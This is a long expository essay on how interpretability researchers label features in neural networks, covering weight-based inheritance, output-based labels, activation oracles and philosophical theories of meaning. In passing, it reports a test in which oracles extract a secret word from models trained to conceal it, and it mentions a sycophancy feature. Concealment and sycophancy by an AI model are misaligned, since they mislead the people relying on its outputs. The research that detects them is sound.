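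A feature can inherit several unrelated meanings through its weights if the earlier neurons respond to more than one thing. InceptionV1 has no pure car neuron in the layer after its car neuron. It spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect other things, especially dogs. A label inherited from these neurons would be something like "dog or car", and every feature built from them would inherit both meanings. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, there are 25 possible relations between meanings and only one connection to represent them all. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are attempts to find units that don't have this problem.

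### The weight between two transcoder latents

The direct contribution of one transcoder latent to a later one, zᵢ(dᵢ·eⱼ), follows from the fact that every layer of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream. If we leave out constant terms and the transcoders' errors, the vector h that reaches a later transcoder at a given token is

h = x + a + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ

where x is the token's embedding (the vector with which the model represents the token at the start), a is everything the attention layers have added, and the sum runs over the latents of all earlier transcoders, with activations zᵢ and decoder vectors dᵢ.

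The later latent j takes the dot product of h with its encoder vector eⱼ, adds its bias, and fires if the result is high enough. Since a dot product distributes over a sum, the result is

eⱼ·h + bⱼ = eⱼ·x + eⱼ·a + Σᵢ zᵢ(dᵢ·eⱼ) + bⱼ

Latent i contributes the term zᵢ(dᵢ·eⱼ), in which only zᵢ depends on the input. If the dot product dᵢ·eⱼ is 0.5, latent i contributes 2 when its activation is 4, 0.5 when its activation is 1, and nothing when it is off. Researchers call the dot product a *virtual weight* because it is a product of the model's parameters rather than a parameter itself.

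Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, make the same point about combining SAEs and transcoders. With both in place, effects that pass through feed-forward layers, and through the vectors that attention heads move between tokens, are strictly linear, so researchers don't have to approximate a latent's causal effect.

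An attention head brings information from an earlier token to the current one. Its contribution to latent j is the product of the attention score, which determines how much the head takes from the earlier token, and the dot product of eⱼ with what the head brings. Because the score changes with the input, no fixed number can describe the connection. The rescaling of activations between layers has a similar effect. *Circuit Insights* describes a correction that treats attention patterns, rescaling and other non-linear steps as constants for one particular input. This gives more reliable contributions for that input, but the connection then varies between inputs.

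### How WeightLens turns weights into labels

WeightLens, a method that Elena Golimblevskaia and colleagues introduced in *Circuit Insights*, uses the fixed part of the connection to label latents. It needs neither a dataset nor a language model to write the labels. It starts with the earliest layer and works forwards, so when it reaches a latent it has already tried to label everything before it. For each latent, it goes through four steps:

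1. It takes the dot product of the latent's encoder vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. This gives a number for each token, which measures how strongly the token's own embedding pushes the latent towards firing.
2. It converts these numbers to *z-scores*, which measure distance from the mean in standard deviations, and keeps the outliers as candidates. The threshold is 4 for GPT-2 Small and 4.5 for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.
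3. It calculates the virtual weights from the latents in all earlier layers, selects the outliers with a threshold of 3, and adds the token labels of those latents to the candidates. This is the step in which the latent inherits.
4. It runs the model on each candidate token by itself and keeps only the tokens that activate the latent.

The last step also merges different forms of a word, such as "prepare" and "preparing". The label can also include the tokens that the latent promotes in the output, but the single-token check can't confirm those.

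A latent in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B shows why the third step is necessary. It fires on forms of the word "all", but its highest-scoring tokens in the first step are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. A latent in layer 18 has a very strong connection to it, and that latent's own top tokens include "All", "all" and "ALL", so the layer-20 latent can inherit the right candidates. Golimblevskaia and colleagues checked the connection on a real input, "The team completed all". The layer-18 latent contributed 8.03 to the layer-20 latent, second only to the embedding of "all" at 8.91.

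The fourth step is necessary because many outliers are accidental. If the virtual weights to a latent were normally distributed noise, about 0.13% of them would have a z-score above 3. The Gemma transcoders have about 16,000 latents in each layer, so a latent would have around 20 accidental connections from every earlier layer. For example, a latent in layer 21 fires on insects that live on plants, especially their larvae, but one of its strongest connections comes from a latent for questions and FAQ pages. Without this step, accidental connections would influence the labels, and later latents would inherit the errors.

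### How many latents get a label

WeightLens produced a validated label for 58.8% of the latents in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. All three models are small, and the method was most successful with GPT-2 Small, the oldest.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared these labels with two kinds of labels based on activations. The first came from Neuronpedia, a public website with labels for the features of many models. They made the second with MaxAct*, a procedure from Puri and colleagues that shows a language model 15 texts drawn from the 1,000 that activate a latent most. The comparison used the four FADE scores and about 250 latents per layer. Averaged over the ten layers of Gemma-2-2B for which *Circuit Insights* gives results, the scores are:

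| Labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeightLens | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Neuronpedia | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| MaxAct* | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.04 |

WeightLens scores clearly higher on clarity, which measures whether new texts written to fit the label activate the latent. But the check in the fourth step makes a high score likely, since each token in the label has already activated the latent once. WeightLens scores about the same as the other methods on responsiveness and worse on purity, so the latents it labels respond strongly to more things that the labels leave out. Faithfulness is close to zero for every method. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suspect this is because changing one transcoder latent rarely has much effect on the output when the model has other ways to produce it.

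These averages probably overstate how well WeightLens performs. Latents it can't label have no WeightLens score, so the comparison presumably covers the latents that suit the method. But the latents it can't label also have worse Neuronpedia labels, so they seem to be hard to describe by any method, not only one that relies on weights.

Adding the promoted tokens to the WeightLens labels lowered their average clarity to 0.56. Having a language model rewrite the combined list as a sentence made little difference, which supports the claim that the method does not need one.

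In Gemma and Llama, both the share of labelled latents and the quality of the labels fall in the middle layers. The average clarity of WeightLens labels in Gemma is 0.67 in layer 4, 0.42 in layer 10, 0.47 in layer 12 and 0.80 in layer 18. Activation-based labels are also worse in the middle layers, with MaxAct* at 0.33 in layer 12. Most latents in that layer respond to very specific patterns in context, which makes them hard to interpret even though only about six are active per token. In later layers, tokens become useful for interpretation again. Latents there often link a word to its usual continuation, such as "apologize" to "for".

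GPT-2 has no such fall. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest that RoPE causes the fall in Gemma and Llama by introducing further non-linearities. RoPE is a method of encoding the positions of tokens, which GPT-2 does not use. The researchers did not test this explanation, and the models also differ in size, age and training data.

### What the single-token check excludes

The inputs to the two car detectors could be the tokens "wheel", "window" and "body" instead of parts of a picture. With a bias of −0.5, each token would activate the detector by itself, so all three would pass the check. The label "wheel, window, body" would be correct if read as a list of alternatives. With a bias of −2, no token would activate the detector by itself, so WeightLens would give it no label.

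The check therefore distinguishes the detectors, which weights without biases, strongest inputs and the FADE scores all failed to do. But it does so by rejecting the detector that needs all its parts, even though that detector's weights are just as informative. A validated WeightLens label always means "any of these tokens". The 32.7% figure for Gemma is the share of latents that some single token can activate, and does not estimate how many compounds we could label if we also knew the rule for combining their parts.

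Some latents belong partly to each type. Neuronpedia describes one latent in layer 3 of Gemma as responding to Python code that uses matplotlib, a library for drawing plots. WeightLens finds that the token "receptor" activates it, and many of its strongest natural inputs contain that word. A layer-2 latent for "plots" and "plotted" also connects strongly to it, but these tokens don't activate it by themselves, so they fail the check. The resulting label is correct about "receptor" but omits the plotting code. Such labels help explain the low purity scores.

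The check can also pass a token that activates the latent only in some contexts. WeightLens relies on the assumption that a good candidate activates the latent in any context, but the check tests the candidate alone. For example, "wheel" would pass for the version of the any-part detector that a bicycle frame suppresses. The label would then not show that wheels on bicycles don't activate the detector, although the negative weight that causes this is among the detector's largest. The same paper's other method, CircuitLens, uses real texts to handle latents that depend on context.

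### Where the chain of labels starts

Inherited labels have to start from parts that someone labelled by other means, so Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, puts understanding the neurons before understanding the weights between them. Olah and colleagues interpret InceptionV1's neurons partly through synthesised images and through photographs that strongly activate them.

An error in an earlier feature's label spreads to every label built on it. If the unit called "wheel" also fires on dinner plates, the label "windows above wheels" is wrong for the car neuron, and examining the car neuron's own weights will not reveal the mistake. A defender of inheritance can reply that all explanations by parts stop somewhere, and according to Rabiza, they stop at components that a field considers unproblematic. Stopping there is reasonable for edges and curves, which researchers have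 tested in many ways, but less so for a latent whose one-line label nobody has checked.

WeightLens has a better starting point because it begins with tokens. People chose the vocabulary, so it is already known what the embedding of "all" stands for. However, every label is a list of tokens. A latent that inherits "kitten", "puppy" and "cub" is labelled with those three words, and a person or a language model has to supply the idea of young animals. The method also relies on activations, because it takes candidate tokens from the weights and then runs a small experiment with inputs to decide which are right.

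### Interference between weights

The formula for virtual weights gives a number for every pair of latents, including unrelated pairs. The numbers for unrelated pairs cannot all be zero, because in superposition the latents have many more directions than the residual stream has dimensions. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√d in size. With 256 dimensions this is about 0.06, and the largest of 4,096 such products would be about 0.22 by chance. Trained directions are not random, but they are just as crowded. An *interference weight* is a connection that results from this crowding and is either irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

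Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, identified such weights in a real transformer with one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. They fitted a transcoder with 4,096 latents to its feed-forward layer and wrote out the virtual weights between its tokens, positions, latents and outputs, about 331 million in all. They then assessed each weight's *effectiveness*, an estimate of how much the model's output probabilities would change without it, and its *helpfulness*, the amount by which the model's average error rises when they remove it. A harmful weight therefore has negative helpfulness.

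In one example, the model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any output favours "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Any effect this weight has makes the prediction worse, but the effect is usually small because the rest of the model outweighs it. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights by effectiveness, "utions" dropped out of the top places and "E" rose to second. This example involves no transcoder latents, only tokens and outputs with known meanings, so a badly trained transcoder cannot explain the interference.

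Large weights sometimes do show what a latent responds to. For a latent that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights come from pieces of Chinese characters. But ranking weights by size can fail badly, as it does for a latent that fires on line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, so a method that looked only for large positive connections would label it with positions. The weight from the line-break token is one of many weak ones, and other whitespace tokens have the strongest negative weights. Turner and colleagues found that the position weights hardly matter, because information about position also arrives through attention and almost cancels them. The latent fires when attention brings evidence of code from earlier tokens, and the negative weights stop it from firing on whitespace other than line breaks.

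Removing the least effective weights helps, but not enough to make the model readable. When Turner and colleagues removed 70% of the virtual weights, the model's error, about 3.3 nats at the end of training, rose by only 0.01 nats. When they removed 85%, it rose by less than 0.1. But nearly half the weights in a random sample were helpful on average, so even a one-layer model has tens of millions of connections that help. Turner and colleagues suspect that the remedy is a better set of units that needs fewer connections, rather than a better way of filtering these ones.

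An earlier proposal from the same group at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, corrects each virtual weight with data. It is called *target-weighted expected residual attribution*, or TWERA:

TWERAᵢⱼ = (E[zᵢzⱼ] / E[zⱼ]) × (dᵢ·eⱼ)

E is the average over a dataset. The fraction is the average activation of the earlier latent i, weighted by how strongly the later latent j is active on each token. TWERA is therefore the typical contribution of i to j when j fires.

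Suppose a car latent fires with an activation of 2 on 100 tokens, and two earlier latents each have a virtual weight of 0.5 to it. A wheel latent has an activation of 3 on all 100 tokens, so the fraction is 3 and its TWERA is 1.5. A latent for French recipes has an activation of 3 on only one of the tokens. Its fraction is 0.03 and its TWERA is 0.015, so the accidental connection is close to zero.

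The correction loses one advantage of using weights, because the result depends on the dataset again. *Circuit Insights* reports that TWERA values often differ greatly from the original weights. A tiny virtual weight can rank near the top because the two latents are often active together. TWERA also hides suppression. The bicycle-frame feature that switches off the any-part car detector is never active at the same time as the detector, so E[zᵢzⱼ] is zero and a weight of −3 becomes 0. The effectiveness measure also depends on data, since Turner and colleagues estimated it from about 537 million tokens of training text.

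### Reading the rule of combination from the signs

Virtual weights show which latents feed a compound, but not how the compound combines them. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) make this criticism of circuits built from SAEs and transcoders in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*. They argue that such circuits show which features influence others on a given input, but not the function the network computes from them. They instead work directly on the original weights and biases, sorting them into positive, negative and zero, and looking for patterns that reveal a Boolean expression (one made with AND, OR and NOT).

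Their theory, called *feature channel coding*, is that a network assigns each feature a *code*, a set of several neurons, and sends all the inputs needed for the feature to the same set. Every neuron in the code then performs the same calculation. For the feature "x₃ AND x₆", where each input is 0 or 1, the calculation is

ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1)

which gives 1 if both inputs are present and 0 otherwise. In their illustration, x₃ and x₆ each have a weight of 1 to neurons 4 and 10 and a weight of 0 to the others. These matching positive entries in the weight matrix are the evidence that the network combines the two inputs.

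A code has several neurons so that features can share them. Suppose that "x₂ AND x₄" uses neurons 4 and 6, a second AND involving x₃ uses neurons 4 and 10, and only x₂ and x₃ are present. Neuron 4 receives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and fires, although neither expression is true. Neurons 6 and 10 each receive 1 − 1 = 0 and stay off, so a later layer that requires both neurons of a code will correctly treat both features as absent. The inputs that activate neuron 4 would look like a confusing mixture, but the pattern of weights across neurons would still show two separate ANDs.

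Adler and colleagues found these codes in small networks, mostly with a single hidden layer, that had learned Boolean formulas by ordinary training. The patterns were much more common than expected by chance, and they developed gradually during training. For formulas made of ANDs joined by OR, with no NOTs, the researchers recovered the codes and the whole computation from the weight matrices alone. They did the same for a simple one-dimensional version of a vision task. When the formulas became too large for the codes to fit, the networks' accuracy broke down.

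One result shows that a compound may not have the parts we would expect. Some networks had to learn formulas of the opposite form, with ORs joined by AND. They learned the equivalent formulas given by De Morgan's laws, which turn "(a OR b) AND (c OR d)" into "NOT ((NOT a AND NOT b) OR (NOT c AND NOT d))". Both formulas are true for the same inputs, so studying the inputs that activate the compound could not distinguish them. But a label based on the weights would have different components from one based on the task.

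This work shows that weights can reveal compounds that need several inputs at once, which WeightLens excludes. The signs of the weights and bias are not enough, though. Both car detectors have three positive weights and a negative bias, and we can tell only from the size of the bias whether a detector needs all its parts. The trained networks also use a soft version of the logic, ReLU(xᵢ + xⱼ − b), with real-valued inputs, so one strong input can exceed b without the other, as a strong wheel signal could in the car detector. In these experiments the researchers chose the variables and knew what each one meant, whereas in a language model somebody would first have to find and label the inputs to each layer. The analysis of deeper networks is also still preliminary.

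## Meaning fixed by what a feature does to the output

On a third view, a feature means whatever the rest of the network uses it for. The evidence is then what happens after the feature fires, whereas incoming weights and strong inputs are evidence about what makes it fire. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on sentences about business and financial competition. Amplifying it makes the model write about war. Neither fact gives a good label by itself, but together they suggest that the feature promotes the idea of war in business and social settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war".

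### Labels from promoted tokens

Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose two ways to find which tokens a feature promotes. Each produces a list, from which a language model writes the feature's label.

*VocabProj*, short for vocabulary projection, needs only the feature's decoder vector d. A transformer predicts the next token by multiplying the final state of the residual stream by an *unembedding matrix* W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a *logit*. VocabProj applies this step directly to d:

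w = W_U · LayerNorm(d)

LayerNorm is the rescaling the model performs just before it calculates the logits. The highest entries of w belong to the tokens the feature promotes, and the lowest to the tokens it suppresses. The calculation treats d as if it reached the end of the network unchanged, so it misses anything later layers do with d.

*TokenChange* includes the feature's effects through the later layers. The experimenter runs 32 random passages through the model with and without the feature held at a high value, then averages the change in each token's logit. This takes a few runs of the model, compared with one matrix multiplication for VocabProj and a run over a large collection of text to find a feature's strongest inputs.

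The researchers compared these labels with labels made from the strongest inputs, on about 12,000 features from four models. Most were SAE latents, and the rest were neurons. Each label had to pass two tests:

- For the *input test*, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the label, and five that should not. The label passed if the first five had the higher average activation.
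- For the *output test*, the experimenters amplified the feature and let the model continue openings such as "I think". They did the same with two randomly chosen features. A judge then had to pick the set of texts that matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

Labels based on a feature's strongest inputs usually scored better on the input test, and labels based on the tokens it promotes scored better on the output test, with differences of up to 15–30%. Combining all three methods beat each single method on both tests, by 6–10% in Gemma-2-2B, with one exception. An elaborate version of the strongest-input method, which generated several labels and kept the one with the best simulation score, did best on the input test.

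These tests are fairly lenient. One sentence that activates the feature strongly can raise the average enough for a label to pass the input test, even if the other four fail. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also describe the output test as noisy. But the pattern held across models, and it agrees with FADE's earlier finding that labels made from promoted tokens were the most faithful to a feature's effects.

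The researchers then compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 latents of Gemma-2-2B, using only labels that had passed both tests.

| Relation between the labels | Share |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Each describes a different aspect, and together they give a fuller description | 23% |
| The promoted tokens express a more general concept | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

One latent in the second group fires on references to political events and promotes words for days, weeks and months. For more than half of these latents, the two labels were not similar, even though each had passed both tests. Some of the disagreement may come from vague labels. In the example with no clear relation, the label from the strongest inputs is "mentions of notable locations, organizations, or events", which would fit many latents.

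The tokens a latent promotes can also help find inputs that activate it when the dataset contains none. Up to 29% of the latents in some Gemma SAEs appear to be *dead*, meaning that no text in the dataset activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried about 1,600 prompts on each of 1,850 dead latents, making the prompts from the latent's promoted and suppressed tokens or from labels based on them. They activated 62% of the dead latents in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in feed-forward layers. Most of the successful prompts were a single token after the marker that begins a text. A prompt counted as successful if the latent fired at all, and with so many attempts some successes may be accidents. Still, the decoder vector is always available, even for a latent that can't be labeled from its strongest inputs because none are known.

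Both methods describe a feature in tokens, so they are poorly suited to features that are hard to express in words, such as one for a position in the text. Labels from VocabProj are also worse in early layers, where more of the network lies between the feature and the output.

### A latent that fires on "on" and promotes "the basis of"

*Circuit Insights* gives the example of latent 91 in layer 21 of Gemma-2-2B, which fires on "on" and on certain verbs. A label listing those tokens would be accurate but would leave out the latent's main effect, which is to make the model write phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". In one text it fires at the end of "shall be conducted on", and the model continues with "the basis of the results". In another it fires after a sentence proposing a new mechanism, and the model then explains what the mechanism is based on.

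The example comes from CircuitLens, the method for latents that depend on context. Starting from the token on which the latent fires most strongly, the model writes 15 more tokens. The latent's contribution to the logit of a token y is

z × (d · J · u)

where z is the latent's activation, d is its decoder vector, and u is the vector in the unembedding matrix that belongs to y. J is the correction for attention and rescaling on this one input. The method marks the tokens that the latent influenced and passes them to a language model, which writes the label.

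VocabProj might find "basis" and "based", but it ranks single tokens, so it can't show that the latent promotes a phrase. CircuitLens can show this, but it takes a lot of compute because every new token requires a forward and a backward pass through the model. Even in deep layers, a latent mostly influences the first new token, and latents in early layers rarely contribute directly to the output.

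CircuitLens also traces which earlier tokens helped activate the latent through attention. In the first text, these include "work" and "conducted". A reasonable label based on both the input and output evidence would be "a piece of work whose basis the text is about to give". Neither the activating tokens nor the promoted phrases would be enough on their own to suggest it.

### Ranking units by contribution

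A unit can be very active and still work against the network's answer. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, therefore rank the units of an image network by contribution instead of activation. In its simplest form, the contribution of unit j to an output y is

hⱼ × ∂y/∂hⱼ

where hⱼ is the unit's activation and ∂y/∂hⱼ is the amount by which y rises for a small increase in hⱼ. Suppose one unit has an activation of 3 and a slope of −0.5, and another has an activation of 1 and a slope of 2. The first is three times as active, but its contribution is −1.5, while the second contributes 2.

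Because the slope can change from point to point, Melander and colleagues averaged it over ten steps, using a method called Integrated Gradients. The contributions then add up to the output. For each of 50,000 photographs, they calculated how much each *channel* at several depths of ResNet-50 contributed to the network's top answer. A channel is the set of units that apply the same detector at different places in the image.

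Contributions were sparser than activations at every depth, which means that many active channels contributed little to the answer. In early layers, the same channel tended to contribute positively to the answer in some parts of an image and negatively in others. The positive and negative contributions became less correlated in later layers.

The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on the contributions to find groups of channels that act together. For the class "black widow", they took the two groups most correlated with it and removed 2% of the channels. The network largely lost its ability to recognise black widows but classified other images about as well as before. Across all 1,000 classes, groups found from contributions were better targets for removal than groups found from activations, and fewer channels had to be removed before the network stopped recognising a class. This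 is good evidence that contributions are a more reliable guide than activations to which channels an answer depends on. The method was less effective in a vision transformer. The groups come only from positive contributions, so they omit inhibition, which activations also fail to show.

A unit's contribution combines what the unit responds to with what it affects. Melander and colleagues borrow neuroscience terms for these, calling them the unit's *receptive field* and *projective field*. If a unit feeds an output through a fixed positive weight, ranking its inputs by contribution gives the same order as ranking them by activation, so the complete car would still rank first for the any-part car detector. The two rankings differ when the weight is negative, when the slope changes from input to input, or when we compare several units on one image.

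### Having a language model describe a direction

The most direct way to use the network's own later layers is to insert a feature's direction into them and prompt the network to describe its meaning. This produces a label without examples of the feature's inputs or a list of its parts. Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced an early version, Patchscopes, in 2024, using a model with no special training for the task.

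Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train the model first. An *activation oracle* is a copy of a language model that answers questions about activations. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, after the second layer, the researchers add the vector v that they want to understand to the existing activation h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

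This rescales the added vector to the length of h. The oracle is trained on about a million examples. It answers questions about a hidden instruction, classifies texts from their activations, and predicts the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations.

One test used models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The word was nowhere in the text, so the oracle must have obtained it from the activations. But the vectors in this test were whole activations, which contain many features at once. Karvonen and colleagues also trained oracles to label SAE latents and reported mixed results.

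*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains models specifically to label latents. It adds a latent's decoder vector at one layer and fine-tunes only the layers after it to produce the latent's label. The best model, based on Gemma-3-27B, agreed with Neuronpedia's label for 52% of a broad sample of new latents and 56% of a sample that met a stricter standard. Without this training, the same model agreed for less than 3%. Agreement was lower for latents in later layers, falling to about 25% near the end of the network.

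The model also produced sensible labels for pairs of directions. A direction for "love and enthusiasm" combined with one for "coffee and its contexts" gave "love of coffee", and directions for rivers and overflowing gave "river overflow". These are selected examples, and a fluent language model could produce a natural phrase from two topics without information about how the original network would combine them.

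Methods like this are not fully independent of the other views. The labels that Meng and colleagues used for training came from Neuronpedia, which bases them on each latent's strongest inputs. If those labels are systematically too narrow, the model learns to write narrow labels, and a high rate of agreement won't reveal the problem. *SAEExplainer* (2026) also depends on inputs, since during training it scores candidate labels by the latent's activations. A decoder vector also doesn't include the bias, so the model couldn't distinguish the two car detectors if they wrote the same vector into the network.

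It is also doubtful whether these descriptions show how a network *uses* a direction, because fine-tuning changes the later layers that use it in the original model. A correct answer shows that the fine-tuned model can extract the information from the vector, which is closer to what a probe shows. A wrong answer may mean only that the model failed to extract information that was there. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether an activation contains a concept from whether the oracle can describe it, and finds that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check.

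*Natural language autoencoders*, which Kit Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, avoid training on existing labels. One copy of the model turns an activation into a description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so a description can be false as long as it lets the second copy recover the activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) criticizes the method. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the descriptions contain false claims about the input text, at a rate that doesn't fall with training. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims by extending the method. They also found that results on all their tests improved early in training, but longer training could worsen results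 on some of the auditing tasks.

### Information, use and function

The methods for labelling features correspond roughly to philosophical theories of content. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers finds two principles at work in many of these theories:

- On an *information* principle, a state represents X if it carries information about X, which means that it correlates with X under the relevant conditions. Causal theories are similar, and hold that a state represents whatever typically causes it.
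- On a *use* principle, a state represents X, roughly, if it drives further processing and behaviour directed at X.

Labelling a feature by the inputs that activate it most strongly relies on the information it carries, while labelling it by the tokens it promotes relies on how the model uses it. The two methods often agree. For example, Anthropic's researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that activates on text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they amplified it, the model kept talking about the bridge.

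Inheritance is based on causes, but the causes are other features instead of things in the world, so it fits neither principle neatly. It most resembles *conceptual-role* theories, in which a concept's content depends on how it interacts with other concepts. Those theories also include a concept's effects on other concepts, which a label based only on incoming weights leaves out.

Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither information nor use is enough on its own to fix meaning. Appealing to information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Appealing to use works better for these concepts but often leaves several contents possible, so many recent theories combine the two.

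Theories based on *function*, which philosophers call teleosemantic, add a standard of correctness. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, trace them to work by Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske in the 1980s. On these theories, a state represents whatever its function is to indicate or to enable the system to respond to. In classical versions, the function comes from evolution, and a state has its content because systems of that kind evolved to use it to guide successful behaviour. A state can fail to perform its function and still have it, just as a heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood.

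### The disjunction problem

Any theory of content has to allow for error, but the simplest information-based theory doesn't. Landau and Keren illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose dogs activate a state, but a horse in poor light sometimes activates it too. We want to say that the state means "dog" and that its response to the horse is a mistake. But if a state means whatever activates it, this one means "dog or horse in poor light", and its response to the horse is correct. The same reasoning applies to every apparent mistake, so the state can never be wrong. Fodor called this the *disjunction problem* because each apparent mistake becomes another item in a list joined by "or".

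Chalmers notes that other bridges can also activate the Golden Gate Bridge latent. We can call these activations errors, or say that the latent means "the Golden Gate Bridge or certain similar bridges". Correlation with the inputs can't show which is right, since both descriptions fit the same activations.

The any-part car detector is the clearest example of the disjunction problem. It outputs 2.5 for a complete car and 0.5 for a lone wheel. Researchers who label it by the inputs that activate it most strongly call it a car detector, which makes its response to the wheel an error. In effect, they avoid the disjunction problem by using strong activations to fix the meaning and then judging weak ones by it. This needs a justification, because the detector's weights produce the weak activations just as they produce the strong ones.

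Ignoring weak activations is reasonable when they are interference from other features. But the detector's response to a wheel comes from its own weights and bias, not from interference.

Another possible justification for labelling a detector by its strongest inputs is that the rest of the network ignores weak activations. Suppose the next unit calculates ReLU(detector − 2). The complete car gives 0.5, while a lone wheel, or any two parts, gives 0. The any-part detector then affects the network only when all three parts are present, and "car" is a good label. If the next unit has no such threshold, a lone wheel pushes the network towards "car" a fifth as hard as a complete car does. In both cases, the label's justification depends on how the network uses the detector, so labelling by the strongest inputs relies on the third view.

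Even if activation measures confidence, so that 0.5 is a cautious "possibly a car" rather than an error, no threshold on it can separate the detector's right responses from its wrong ones. The detector outputs 0.5 both for a parked car with only one wheel visible behind a hedge and for a spare wheel in a shed, and only the first response is right. Strong activations can be wrong too. The detector outputs 2.5 in a scrapyard where a wheel, a window and a car body lie apart, although there is no complete car.

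Theories based on function would use the detector's history to settle these cases. If training preserved the weight from the wheel input because partly hidden cars were common, then indicating such cars is part of the detector's function, and its response to a spare wheel is an error. If the weak responses never helped the network, they are not part of that function. Researchers could look for evidence that they helped by suppressing only the weak activations and checking whether the network does worse on its training data. This would resemble how Turner, Wu and Batson measured the helpfulness of single weights, though testing the finished network shows only whether the weak responses help now, not whether they helped during training.

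The best-known objection to such theories is Donald Davidson's story of Swampman. Lightning strikes a swamp and creates an exact physical copy of a person. The copy behaves just as the person would, but it has no evolutionary history, so on the classical theory its states have no content. By the same reasoning, a network whose random starting weights happened to match those of a trained network would represent nothing.

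Landau and Keren present a reply by the philosopher Nicholas Shea. He accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but holds that they can acquire it once Swampman interacts with its environment and learns from feedback. Functions can come from learning or design as well as evolution. This account suits neural networks, which acquire their weights through training. It also covers the curve detectors that Nick Cammarata and colleagues built by hand, which have a function by design.

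### Why inheritance passes the problem to the parts

Inheritance takes the label "car" from the labels "wheel", "window" and "car body", without considering what activates the compound, but it still faces the disjunction problem. Suppose the wheel unit also fires on dinner plates, and the car detector responds to a plate. If the wheel unit means "wheel", it sent the detector a false signal. If it means "wheel or plate", the signal was true, and the compound's label should mention plates. The car detector's weights don't determine which reading is correct. That depends on what fixes the meaning of the wheel unit, and if researchers labelled that unit by its strongest inputs, the same problem applies to its label.

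The weights also don't show how the compound *should* combine its parts. Even the detector with a bias of −2 fires on a lone wheel if the wheel signal is strong enough. Someone who labels it "wheel and window and body" would call this an error, even though this output follows from its weights and bias.

The regress can end at tokens, where WeightLens starts its chain of labels, because token embeddings have a function by design. But WeightLens labels each later latent with a list of the tokens that activate it, so the latent's meaning becomes the full disjunction of those tokens. If the function of the latent it labels "receptor" actually concerns plotting code, the response to "receptor" might be an error, but this method cannot classify it as one.

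### Objections to meaning as use

The first difficulty with the third view is that a feature can cause something without representing it. Chalmers discusses a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model is being sycophantic, or excessively flattering. But a person can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the latent may be part of a disposition to flatter without representing flattery. Similarly, latent 91 may represent the idea that one thing rests on another, or it may just make the model write "based on". A defender of the use view can answer that for most practical purposes the label needs only to describe the effect. This is a fair reply if the aim is to control the model, but it means giving up the claim that the label states the feature's content.

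A feature's effects on the output can also be consistent with several meanings. Chalmers gives the example of *causal tracing*, in which researchers find the activations that matter most when a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They can then edit the network so that it answers "Rome" and advises flying to Rome to see the tower. These outputs suggest a changed belief about where the tower is, but the edited model doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "The Eiffel Tower", so the edit may have changed something narrower.

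The usual reply is to combine what a feature carries information about with how the network uses it. Chalmers describes a network trained on the board game Othello, in which a probe could read the state of each square from the activations. When researchers changed the activations so that the probe read a white piece in place of a black one, the network's moves suited the changed board. The correlation suggests what the activations represent, and the intervention confirms that the network uses them accordingly. Gur-Arieh and colleagues got good results by combining inputs and outputs, which supports doing the same when labelling features.

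A use theory that counts every effect as part of a feature's meaning also has a disjunction problem. If a feature promotes "war", "battle" and, through interference, a fragment of an unrelated name, then it means all three, and no effect can be a mistake. VocabProj avoids this by taking only the top 50 and bottom 50 tokens, so the strength of an effect again determines whether it belongs to the meaning. Harding's 2024 account of representation, which Chalmers cites, requires information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. Chalmers regards the last requirement more as a test for theories of content than as something that fixes content. Current methods for labelling features by their outputs do not include such a test.

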